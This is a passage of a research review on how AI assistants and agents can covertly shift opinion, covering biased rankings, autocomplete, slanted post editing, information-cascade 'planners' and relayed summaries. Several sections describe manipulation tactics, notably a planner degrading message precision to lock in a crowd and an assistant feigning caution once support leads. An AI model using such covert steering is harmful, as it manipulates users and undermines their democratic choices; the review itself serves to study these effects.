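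Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay, with participants who had no strong opinion on the topic. They report shifts of 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%. These are percentage increases in the number of people choosing the favoured side. In the AI experiment, that number rose from 124 to 155 out of 246, so the 25.0% shift was a net gain of about 13 people in every 100.

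Most participants didn't notice the bias. In the Indian experiment, which took place during the 2014 general election, 99.5% of more than 2,000 participants showed no awareness of it. In a US experiment of similar size, 8.6% recognised it. In Epstein and Li's experiment on AI, 38.2% did, which they describe as normal when researchers don't disguise the bias, for example by putting a page for the other side near the top. The true figures may be higher, because Epstein and Li asked only whether anything had bothered participants, and someone can notice a one-sided list without minding it. They didn't ask about bias directly because that tends to inflate the figures.

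The 8.6% who recognised the bias moved even further towards the favoured candidate than the others did. Epstein attributes this to people's great faith in whatever a computer produces. That fits the finding in *AI-Supported Information Seeking* that slanted search results had more effect on people who assume machines are objective. But people who notice a slant may also read the top pages more closely, which would itself move them further. Researchers have to randomly assign warnings to find out whether awareness protects people.

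Epstein, Robertson and colleagues tested warnings about biased search rankings in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2017), using experiments with 3,600 people in 39 countries. Without a warning, the biased ranking shifted preferences by 39.0%. An alert about the bias reduced the shift to 22.1%, and a more detailed alert reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results, so that both candidates had equal space near the top, removed the effect completely.

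This research has come largely from one group. Epstein and Li cite 15 works as full or partial replications, at least eight of which report Epstein's own experiments. Epstein is also a campaigner and told the senators that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016. His experiments show what a biased ranking could do to undecided people, but they don't show that Google used one.

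Search engines now often put a direct answer above the list of results. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found a shift of 48.7% when participants saw an answer box above biased results and 44.1% when they saw only the biased results, a difference that could be due to chance. But people who saw the box opened fewer pages, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25, so they had fewer opportunities to see opposing views.

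### Writing with a biased assistant

An assistant can also steer people while they write about their own views. In March 2026, *Science Advances* published two experiments on this by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues, with 2,582 participants. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided. Others used an editor in which GPT-3.5, on the researchers' instructions, suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which the writer could accept by pressing tab. A third group read the AI's arguments as a list, then wrote unaided.

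On a five-point scale, people who used the biased editor ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. The list had a smaller effect. About 30% of the people given the editor accepted none of its suggestions, but their opinions shifted too.

Half a point on that scale would be roughly 12 points out of 100, close to the 13 or 14 points by which an AI that argued openly moved people in the expert-persuader study. The comparison is rough because the topics and participants differed. The suggestions also contained arguments as well as framing. One example in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* completes "In my view" with the claim that the death penalty violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

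In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before the writing task so they could measure how far each person's views shifted. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, the assistant leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified crops, and right on fracking and voting rights for felons. Participants moved towards the assistant's position on all four issues, while the control group's opinions did not change.

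About three-quarters of people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023) reports that most participants in an earlier experiment also missed the bias. Naaman explains in the article that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts with some help.

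Telling people about the bias did not help, Naaman told Scientific American. The researchers told some participants before they wrote and others straight afterwards, and both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who weren't told.

The study doesn't establish why, but Williams-Ceci offers several possible mechanisms, including that people infer their attitudes from what they have just written. If so, a warning about the tool may not help much, because writers regard the essay as their own. The experiments also didn't test whether the shift lasts, or whether months of using such an assistant would add to it.

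### A warning that did work

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, got a different result in a study of 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then had three turns to talk them out of it, with instructions to be as persuasive as possible while staying truthful.

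Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no message, and another quarter read a general notice that AI systems may show bias despite their makers' efforts. The other half read that ChatGPT's training text leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this group also read about donations and remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that linked him to that party, and saw a photograph of him with one of its leaders.

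Among people who saw no message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among those who read about the training text and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman, so the two messages reduced the chatbot's effect by 23% and 28%. The margins of error for these two groups overlap so much that the photograph and the donations may have added nothing. The general notice had no measurable effect.

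In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest warning resisted by writing more than the control group and arguing more with the chatbot. There was little sign that they simply stopped paying attention.

| Experiment | What the warning told people | Reduction in the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, search ranking | The ranking is biased | 43% |
| Epstein and colleagues, search ranking | The same, in more detail | 65% |
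| Dolan, writing assistant | Be careful, the AI is biased | None |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, chatbot | AI systems may be biased | None |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, chatbot | It leans towards the party you oppose | 23% |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison, chatbot | The same, with details about Altman | 28% |

Warnings may have failed in the writing experiment and worked in the chatbot experiment because people need to know the direction of a bias to correct for it. Science News compares one of the writing study's warnings to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. If that warning told participants only that the assistant was biased, and not in which direction, its failure is consistent with that of the general notice in the chatbot experiment.

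The tasks also differed. The warned participants were talking to a chatbot, so they could answer back, and they did. Writers using autocomplete can only accept or ignore a suggestion. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also relied on party loyalty, which would be of little use in a town where some members of both parties want the school back.

The writing study is more relevant to a clerk who drafts a ballot with an assistant, and it suggests that a general disclaimer won't protect her. A resident who reads a finished summary is more like the participants who read the list of arguments, so the effect on her is likely to be smaller than the half-point shift. The search experiments are the closest match for a list that is complete but slanted in its order, and they give some reason to think that a specific alert would help. None of these experiments tested warnings about a list of options for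 a group to vote on.

Steering may be stronger when people choose through a conversation than when they choose from a ranking. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had people pick a book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The participants didn't know that the researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the titles to promote. Promotion through the chatbot had nearly three times the effect of promotion through the search engine.

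Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. ChatGPT was telling participants what most economists believe, so those who resisted it kept more of their mistaken beliefs. In the group without a message, 34.4% completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison's message would presumably reduce an even-handed assistant's influence as much as a slanted one's, so someone who disliked an honest summary could use a similar message to discredit it.

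### A manipulated decision aid

People can also be wrong about whether a system is steering them. In *The Illusion of Choice*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that bases its answers on documents it looks up. They planted misleading sources among the documents and instructed the model to reframe the evidence it found. The decisions were artificial, so each had a known right answer. Manipulation reduced accuracy by up to 50 percentage points among people and up to 28 points among AI agents deciding on someone's behalf.

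The study measured awareness only after the researchers had disclosed the manipulation. Even then, only 60% of the people who had used the manipulated system recognised it. The study can't show how many would have become suspicious unprompted, but the share is probably lower. The false alarm rate was 30% among people and 48% among the agents. After seeing new evidence, 93% of the agents corrected their first answer, compared with 40% of people.

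The false alarms matter because most assistants are presumably not manipulated. Suppose one in ten is, and 1,000 people each judge one assistant with the accuracy found in the study. Of the 100 people with a manipulated assistant, 60 would suspect it, and 270 of the other 900 would wrongly suspect theirs. Fewer than one in five suspicions would be correct, so a developer could truthfully dismiss most complaints.

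The size of the loss provides little evidence about agenda control, because planted sources change what people believe. The 60% figure is more relevant because it suggests that many people can't identify steering in a decision they have just made, even with help.

### What a missing option leaves to notice

The town's ballot doesn't show which options were left off, so a resident can notice the omission only if she has already thought of reopening the school. A warning that the list may be biased leaves her with the same three options. Only a warning that mentions reopening the school would help, because it would put that option back on the agenda.

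That argument is an inference, because the experiments on rankings, writing and chatbots measured how people reacted to what they were shown, not whether they noticed that an option had been removed. Research on choice blindness supports it indirectly. In these experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected, then ask them to justify the choice. Many people don't notice and defend the option they turned down. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) extends this research to feedback on AI systems. If people can overlook the replacement of something they picked moments earlier, they would probably also struggle to notice the absence of something they never saw. But participants in such experiments often have little at stake, and a parent who wants the school reopened would look for that option on the ballot.

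A group also has an advantage over a person searching alone, because one resident who notices can tell the rest. If 20 residents read the ballot and each independently has an 8.6% chance of spotting the omission, the rate at which the US participants spotted a biased ranking, the chance that at least one notices is about 83%. At the Indian rate of 0.5%, it is about 10%. An omission is therefore much more likely to be caught when many people have been discussing the missing option, as in the town, than when hardly anyone has thought of it. Residents who each ask an assistant for options at home lose this protection unless they compare their lists.

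## How small slants in AI-edited messages add up across a population

Residents could compare their lists in an online neighbourhood group, but some would probably ask an AI tool to polish their posts first. If the tool tilts each post slightly in the same direction, their neighbours get a tilted impression of local opinion, adjust their own views, and write posts that the tool tilts again. Tsirtsis and colleagues, who also audited Grok, measured how far models tilt posts and built a mathematical model of what happens when a whole network reads them.

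### The editing experiment

The researchers tested nine language models from five families, eight open and one, GPT-5.6 Luna, proprietary. In one task the models turned a single-sentence argument into a social media post, and in the other they improved a real Twitter post. The texts covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and nuclear energy. The requests were ordinary, such as "Make the following post more engaging", and the models had a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

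The team scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) using text-embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each topic, the researchers averaged the lists for human texts labelled as in favour, did the same for those labelled as against, and scored each new text by which average it was closer to. Together, five embedding models classified about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the arguments correctly.

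The slant is the change in score between the original and the edited text, averaged over samples that represent both sides equally where possible. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, moved Twitter posts towards "in favour" on five of six topics and towards "against" on the sixth, atheism. The other models mostly followed the same pattern, though for a few model-topic pairs the slant was too small to distinguish from chance.

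These averages leave out posts that ended up on the opposite side, because few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view. The researchers counted those reversals separately.

| Topic | Gemma, in favour to against | Gemma, against to in favour | Luna, in favour to against | Luna, against to in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
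| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Luna reversed far fewer posts than Gemma, and on atheism its few reversals went in the opposite direction. Some of the reversals are probably scoring errors, because the scorer got only 82% of the human posts on feminism right, and no human readers checked the edited posts. But the scores do respond to politics. When the researchers told Gemma to support conservative views, its slant in favour of abortion weakened, and stronger wording reversed it.

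The team also asked each model for a statement beginning "I believe that" on each topic and scored it the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the slant of its edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in slant. The models' statements favored atheism, but their edits tended to move posts against it, so an auditor who had only asked for their opinions would have predicted the wrong direction.

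Tone might explain part of this. One Twitter user mocked a United Nations post about ice cracking in summer and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A model returned an earnest warning with a hashtag for climate action, and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.97. Another user asked how the crucifixion could have saved the world when all it started was the Dark Ages, and the edited version described an act that gave hope to billions. In both cases the model replaced sarcasm with something more uplifting. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar with human readers. In that study, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without AI help. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs had AI help thought the AI-assisted writers were more positive, more opinionated and more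 competent.

If tone is the cause, a polishing tool would most hurt whichever side argues by complaining. In the town, that might be the residents who are angry that the school closed. Researchers could test this by giving models posts that take the same position but differ in hostility.

### How the model works

The opinion model adapts one that the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. Everyone has a starting view between 0 and 1. In each round, a person's new view is a weighted average of her starting view and what her neighbours appear to think. The weight on her starting view is her stubbornness. In the original model she sees her neighbours' real views, but here she sees versions the AI has edited.

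In the simplest version, the AI keeps a fixed share of each view, called retention here, and replaces the rest with a fixed opinion, called its neutral point. Suppose everyone starts at 0.5, stubbornness is 0.3, retention is 0.9 and the neutral point is 0.8. A view of 0.5 then appears in an edited message as 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, a shift of 0.03.

After the first round, each person's view is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.53 = 0.521. Their next messages read as 0.549 after editing, which moves everyone's view to 0.534 in the second round. The shift shrinks each round, and the population settles at about 0.557. That is 0.057 above its starting point, nearly twice the shift from a single edit.

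In each round, 30% of a person's view comes from where she started, 63% from what her neighbours actually think, and 7% from the AI, which acts like an extra neighbour whose view is fixed at 0.8. Her neighbours can't hold her in place, because the same influences are moving them. The final view therefore depends only on the starting view and the AI's view, weighted 30 to 7, so everyone ends up 7/37 of the way from 0.5 to 0.8.

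Tsirtsis and colleagues prove a general formula for the ratio between the final shift in average opinion and the shift from one edit:

multiplier = (1 − stubbornness) / (1 − retention × (1 − stubbornness))

The result holds for networks of any shape and for people who start with different views, as long as everyone is equally stubborn and each person influences others as much in total as others influence her.

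| Stubbornness | Weight on starting view | Weight on neighbours | Weight on the AI | Final shift | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 81% | 9% | 0.142 | 4.7 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 63% | 7% | 0.057 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.027 | 0.9 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 27% | 3% | 0.012 | 0.4 |

With retention at 0.9, the network amplifies the slant only if stubbornness is below about 0.47. Above that, the population moves less than a single message does. A small slant is therefore most dangerous on topics where people rely on one another for their opinions, which is probably more true of a local planning question than of abortion.

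Once the population has settled at 0.557, its edited posts read as 0.581, so anyone who judged public opinion from them would overestimate the shift by about 40%. The shift's effect on a vote depends on how many people are near the middle. If everyone moved up by 0.057, only those who would otherwise have ended between 0.443 and 0.5 would change sides.

The shift would also fade if the editing stopped. The people in the example would drift back towards 0.5, closing 30% of the remaining gap in each round. An operator who wanted to influence a vote would therefore need to keep the slant in place until shortly before the vote, but could remove it afterwards without losing the result.

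The AI's neutral point can also be midway between the two sides of an issue. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that heavy use of AI shifted many essays from arguing for or against a position to being neutral. In the model, that corresponds to a neutral point of 0.5. An evenly divided population would stay where it was, but a majority would lose some support. A town that started at 0.7 in favour of reopening the school would settle at about 0.66.

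### Simulations on real networks

Tsirtsis and colleagues then replaced the fixed retention and neutral point with Gemma's measured edits. They ran the model on part of the Twitter network, with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They repeated it on parts of Facebook and Google Plus. In the main runs, 40% of users initially leaned in favour of the topic, average stubbornness was 0.3, and a fixed share of users passed every post through the AI.

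On abortion, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side when nobody used the AI and became more favourable as more people used it. Across topics, opinion shifted more when the edits were more slanted. The shift was greatest when the two sides were almost equal and the AI favoured the smaller one. When 60% of users adopted the tool, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the average effect of a single edit.

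The 8.9 figure is the top of a range, and the simple formula gives a multiplier of at most 2.3 at a stubbornness of 0.3. Part of the difference probably comes from populations with more open-minded people, and part from Gemma's edits, which aren't linear. Several of the published examples turn a mild post into an emphatic one. A ratio can also be high because the single edit had very little effect, so 8.9 doesn't mean that opinion moved far.

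In another variant, people became less stubborn as their neighbours' messages moved away from their starting view, and less likely to use the AI as their own views became more extreme. Opinion then moved further in the AI's direction when people's stubbornness changed little, and when extreme views put them off the AI more. The simple formula would suggest the opposite in both cases, and the paper doesn't explain the result. The direction of the shift seems robust, but its size depends on assumptions about people that nobody has checked.

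The 60% adoption rate is high but not absurd. Tubefilter (2026) reports an estimate by Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, that 41% of long-form public LinkedIn posts and 30% of comments between April and June 2026 were entirely AI-generated. That count excludes posts that people wrote and AI then polished, but includes posts that had no human draft to distort. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that LinkedIn is now replacing its "enhance your post" tool, the kind of feature the experiment imitates, with one that proofreads without changing the writer's voice.

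### Steering by being vague

An AI system can also influence a population without tilting any message, by controlling how reliable its information is. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) models people who decide one after another, for example whether to try a new restaurant. Each person sees what everyone before her chose and gets a private message from the AI about whether the restaurant is good. The AI, which the paper calls the planner, decides how likely each message is to be correct. An altruistic planner's goal is for people to choose correctly, while a biased planner's goal is for everyone to go, whether or not the restaurant is good.

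Suppose people currently think there is a 60% chance that the restaurant is good, and messages are normally right 70% of the time. A person who receives a bad message lowers her estimate to 39% and stays away. People who decide after her see this and become more doubtful too. The chance of a bad message is 46%, so the planner could easily fail to get her to go.

If the planner instead makes the message right only 59% of the time, a message that the restaurant is bad lowers her estimate to just 51%, so she goes whichever message she gets. The next person therefore learns nothing from her choice. The estimate stays at 60%, the planner sends the next person an equally vague message, and everyone goes, which economists call an information cascade. The restaurant has a 40% chance of being bad, and if it is, the crowd never finds out.

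The planner hasn't made anyone more optimistic. Clearer messages would have raised estimates to 78% or lowered them to 39%, and the probability-weighted average of those estimates is also 60%. The planner gains by stopping people from learning while their opinion suits it. If opinion is slightly against the planner, it may do best with the vaguest message that can still change someone's choice. Near the point where everyone would stay away, it may spend resources on clearer messages as a last attempt. When opinion is too unfavorable to change or already secure, it does nothing.

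Arghal and colleagues also ran simulations in which language models played both the planner and the people deciding whether to buy a car. When the car was bad and the planner wanted people to buy it, the harm to buyers cut total welfare by 40% to 50% compared with no planner. For most states of opinion, the planner's choices were within 10% of the mathematical optimum, which shows some skill at pursuing its aim. The researchers had given it that aim, so the simulations don't show that models develop such aims themselves.

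The planner in this model can't lie or leave out facts selectively, it knows no more than the public, and everyone can see how precise each message is. A real assistant has fewer restrictions, so it might do more harm. But the buyers were simulated, not human, and they overreacted to messages that contradicted their beliefs, which made them harder to lock in. In the town, a biased assistant could answer questions about the sale clearly until support for it was slightly ahead, then become noncommittal, which would look like caution.

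### AI help that mixes people with different views

AI mediation can also bring together people with different opinions. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026) reports an experiment with 711 Americans in 80 sessions. Participants discussed a controversial topic in chat groups of three or four for four three-minute rounds, and could change groups after each round. In some sessions, GPT-4o suggested messages as they typed. It either reinforced the participant's own position or also acknowledged the other members' views and looked for common ground, which the researchers call relational assistance.

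The researchers measured segregation as the correlation between the opinions of people in the same group. With relational assistance, it fell by 0.135 on a scale from −1 to 1 over the session, and the decline was clearly different from the trend in sessions without AI. Assistance that reinforced each person's own view didn't change this measure, but groups' average opinions drifted further apart than they did without AI. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw the relational advice but wrote their own messages. Segregation didn't fall, which suggests that people needed the AI's wording as well as its advice.

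Only 6.4% of participants changed their stated position, so the AI mainly changed who stayed in a group with whom. That doesn't contradict the opinion model, in which people's connections are fixed and their views change. In the formula above, the multiplier doesn't depend on who is connected to whom, so mixing people more thoroughly wouldn't reduce the shift in average opinion. A population could therefore become less segregated and more slanted at the same time.

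The developer's instructions also mattered a lot. The same model left groups further apart or better mixed depending on a few lines in its prompt, and participants had no say in those lines.

### What the models leave out

The opinion model includes no one who deliberately argues against the AI's side. If a tenth of what everyone reads came from campaigners who write their own posts and whose opinion stays at 0.2, and the other numbers in the worked example were unchanged, the population would settle at about 0.495, just below where it started. A fairly small organised opposition could therefore cancel the slant if it knew the slant existed.

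The simulated users also publish whatever the AI returns, whereas real people can edit or reject it. Huq and colleagues found that participants wrote more than half of their messages themselves, but when they adopted an AI suggestion, they sent it unchanged 96.3% of the time. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, writers objected to many of the ways the AI had distorted them, yet preferred its version even after learning about the distortions. When the researchers trained a system to reduce the changes that writers disliked, people accepted its text less often. AI writing that distorted more also persuaded readers more. Human review may catch reversals, like the hoax post that became a call for climate action, but there is little reason to expect it to catch a shift of 0.03.

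The model also assumes that users change their views only by reading other people's posts. In Williams-Ceci and Naaman's experiments, however, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position themselves. Adding that effect would increase the predicted shift, though how much would depend on whether the effect lasts.

Nobody has measured such a shift in a real population. Tsirtsis and colleagues call for a large user study on a real platform. LinkedIn's removal of its tool allows an easier but rougher test. If the model is right, posts on contested topics should drift back towards what people would have written unaided. Researchers could compare users who had relied on the tool with similar users who hadn't, although many who relied on it have probably switched to another chatbot.

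## Whether counter-frames and competing AI systems cancel the effect

Campaigners can cancel a slant if they know about it, and in open politics they usually have a rival description ready. When a school might close, the council talks about the town's deficit, parents talk about the long journey to the next school, and the local paper prints both. Someone who uses an AI system to steer a public debate adds one frame to several already there. If competing frames reliably cancelled each other, such steering would achieve little.

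### When rival frames meet

Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether opposing frames cancel each other in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They asked adults and students about a plan to limit urban growth and about an extremist group's request to hold a rally. They varied which frames people read, how often each appeared, and whether an opposing frame appeared too. They also sorted frames by strength, counting a frame as strong if it appealed to a consideration that people readily think of and find relevant and convincing. Free speech and public safety were strong frames for the rally, since over 70% of respondents mentioned them unprompted.

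Two strong frames on opposite sides largely cancelled each other. When people read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, the strong one had more influence, even if they read the weak one more often. So a leaflet about children's journeys to school could largely offset a ballot paper that mentions the deficit, but one about the building's unusual brickwork probably wouldn't, however many copies the parents delivered. An AI system can put the same emphasis into every conversation, but repeating an unconvincing emphasis may add little. However, reading a frame a few times in an experiment is a poor test of seeing it daily for months.

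Whether competing messages cancel out also depends on when people receive them. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that messages received at the same time neutralised each other. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought carefully about the messages as they read them tended to stick with the first. The more common tendency to favour the latest message adds to the advantage a ballot paper has from being read last.

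Talking with people who have seen a different frame can also cancel a frame's effect. In *Framing and Deliberation* (2003), Druckman and Kjersten Nelson had people read an article on campaign finance reform that stressed either free speech or the power of special interests. Some of them then discussed the issue in small groups. Discussion didn't change the frame's effect when everyone in the group had read the same version, but it eliminated the effect when the group included readers of both.

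In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the counter-frame and made sure people saw it. Outside the laboratory, someone else has to write a counter-frame and get it to people. If every resident had read the same assistant's summary before the town meeting, the meeting would resemble the groups whose members had all seen the same frame, and a lively discussion might not weaken the summary's effect.

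### Whether rival systems offer different frames

Residents could ask another company's AI system for a second description. That helps only if the two systems describe things differently, and they may not. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers were versions of two ideas, time as a river and time as a weaver.

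Agreement about metaphors doesn't prove that models agree about politics, but different models have also shown similar leanings in political tests. In the editing experiment, models from five families mostly tilted posts in similar directions, and in a Dutch test of voting advice, four chatbots favoured the same two parties.

Whether competing systems cancel each other out depends more on the direction of each one's slant than on how many there are. Suppose one assistant moves its users 3 points towards selling the school and a rival moves its users 3 points away. If each has half the town, average opinion stays the same, although every user's view has moved. If four in five residents use the first assistant, the average shifts 1.8 points towards the sale. If the town is split evenly but the rival also moves its users towards the sale, by 2 points, the average shifts 2.5 points, only half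 a point less than if everyone used the first assistant.

AI systems from different developers sometimes slant in opposite directions. On abortion, Grok's explanations on X leaned pro-life and Gemma's edits leaned pro-choice, but most of Grok's slant came from a single line in its instructions. Without such an instruction, a competing model might not have opposed Gemma's slant.

A further difficulty is that a person who consults several systems will probably paste the same question into each, so any frame in the question reaches all of them. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested how much one kind of wording matters. In one of their scenarios, a disease threatens 600 people. In the gain version, a safe programme saves 200 of them for certain, and a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and otherwise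 saves nobody. The loss version describes the same outcomes as deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the safe programme.

The six models made 11,519 choices across four such scenarios. Some had to choose at once, while others could first read two, three or four of seven information cards about matters such as cost, timing and reliability. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

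| Model | No cards | Two cards | Four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 66 |

Without cards, all six models moved in the same direction, so a user who compared their answers would have seen them agree and might have taken that as confirmation. Reading cards with extra information usually narrowed the gap. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole margin of error lay within 10 points, and 2 of the 18 combinations of model and card limit met that standard. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap was larger with four cards than with none.

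Even the narrowing may overstate how much less sensitive to wording the models became. Most of the cards gave reasons to avoid the gamble, so they would have pushed a model towards the safe option under loss wording even if its sensitivity had not changed.

But these models are fairly old, and all of them answered without a reasoning step. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording, so current reasoning models may be a better check on questions worded this way. They might still be swayed by a frame that stresses one consideration over another, because descriptions that differ in this way aren't equivalent and a model can't find the bias by doing the arithmetic.

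### What survives when AI systems pass messages on

A good counter-frame may reach people only after one or more AI systems have summarised it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied this in *Lost Before Translation* with a version of the telephone game. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then did the same with the result, and so on for 100 steps.

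One text gave two arguments for allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods of single-family homes (cheaper housing and lower emissions) and two against (the character of the neighbourhood and residents' right to a say in zoning). Another gave four arguments about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. The researchers classed half of the arguments as strong and half as weak. They listed eight key ideas for each argument and counted how many remained at the end, both when the four arguments were passed on together and when each was passed on alone.

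| Argument | Class | Key ideas left, alone | Key ideas left, with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower emissions (housing) | Weak | 34% | 14% |
| University's reputation (speaker) | Weak | 38% | 15% |
| Free speech (speaker) | Strong | 18% | 27% |
| Physical safety (speaker) | Strong | 28% | 29% |

On average, strong arguments in the combined texts kept 25% of their key ideas and weak ones 14%, so the chain treated strong and weak frames much as Chong and Druckman's readers had. Arguments for each proposal kept 19% and arguments against kept 20%, so the chain didn't favour either side overall.

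Part of that resemblance may be circular, because Ghafouri and Ferrara checked their classification by asking a language model which arguments were strong. The experiment may partly show that language models keep arguments that language models rate as strong. They also tested only one model with one instruction. Few messages will pass through 100 AI systems, but the gap between strong and weak arguments had appeared by the twentieth step.

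One of the weak arguments was that residents have a right to a say. This is a problem for anyone worried about agenda control, because people who object to a doctored ballot are making the same kind of argument. If parents complain that the council never offered them the school as an option, their point is about procedure, and a summary that also has to cover the deficit and the traffic is likely to leave it out.

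Other texts in the study also lost their dissenters. A news article about a plan to renovate libraries named a councilman who had voted against it. Of the people who read the last version in the chain, 1% could identify him. A text that set out three views on data privacy kept, on average, fewer than one of them.

Tone changed too, mostly at the last step. After 100 relays, angry posts about leaving a job were still recognisably angry in 94% of cases. When the researchers then asked the model to write the message for a human reader, only 59% were still recognisably angry, and most of the rest had become hopeful.

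The relays affected readers less than these losses might suggest. People who read the final version of the text about the speaker rated it 4.5 out of 7 for presenting both sides fairly, compared with 6.5 for the original. They also rated safety 0.4 points more important on a five-point scale. But their support for hosting the speaker was almost the same, at 4.7 and 4.8 out of 7, and they were less confident in it.

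### Agents that argue for people

Residents might avoid a shared summary if each had an AI agent to speak for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built such a system, mostly at Google DeepMind, and describe it in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. Each agent interviews the person it represents, then joins a discussion with four others. After each round, a separate model called the Policy Writer drafts a joint policy.

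In an early test, 1,000 groups of agents representing simulated people wrote rules for how swarms of AI agents should behave. The agents were supposed to work through their disagreements, but every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because they already agreed. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required human approval for some class of action. The agreement could mean that the rules were sensible, or that the agents and the simulated people had too much in common to disagree.

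The researchers then forced a conflict by making the agents divide a budget among four priorities. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one wanted by the person each agent represented. If someone wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40. The similarity is 100 minus half of that, or 80.

In nearly 6,000 discussions, the researchers randomly varied how each agent behaved. Agents had more influence when they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated preferences as numbers or spoke later in the round. Being more analytical made no difference. The same factors mattered when the researchers repeated the experiment with only Gemini models, and the effect sizes below come from that version.

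| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| 100 words per message instead of 5 | about 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | about 3.1 |
| Stating the preferred numbers | 2.5 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 |

These gains are substantial relative to the effect of having an agent in the group at all, which was only 6.2 points compared with the budgets of other groups on the same topic. If the gains add up, an agent with every advantage would be about 12 points ahead of one with none. The advantages presumably depend on other agents not having them, so they might shrink if everybody's agent wrote long, stubborn messages.

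The choice of developer mattered more than the choice among Gemini models. Among agents running on models from five companies, those using Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those using Mistral Large had the least. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were about equal. A resident whose agent ran on a less effective model would lose some influence even if no one slanted anything. She might not find out, since her agent could represent her views accurately and still be outargued.

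Competition between agents also leaves the agenda-setter in place. The Policy Writer, a single Gemini model in every discussion, determined how five positions became one draft. Anthis and colleagues gave it neutral instructions and didn't test a slanted version. Someone who controlled it could let all the agents argue freely and still steer the draft.

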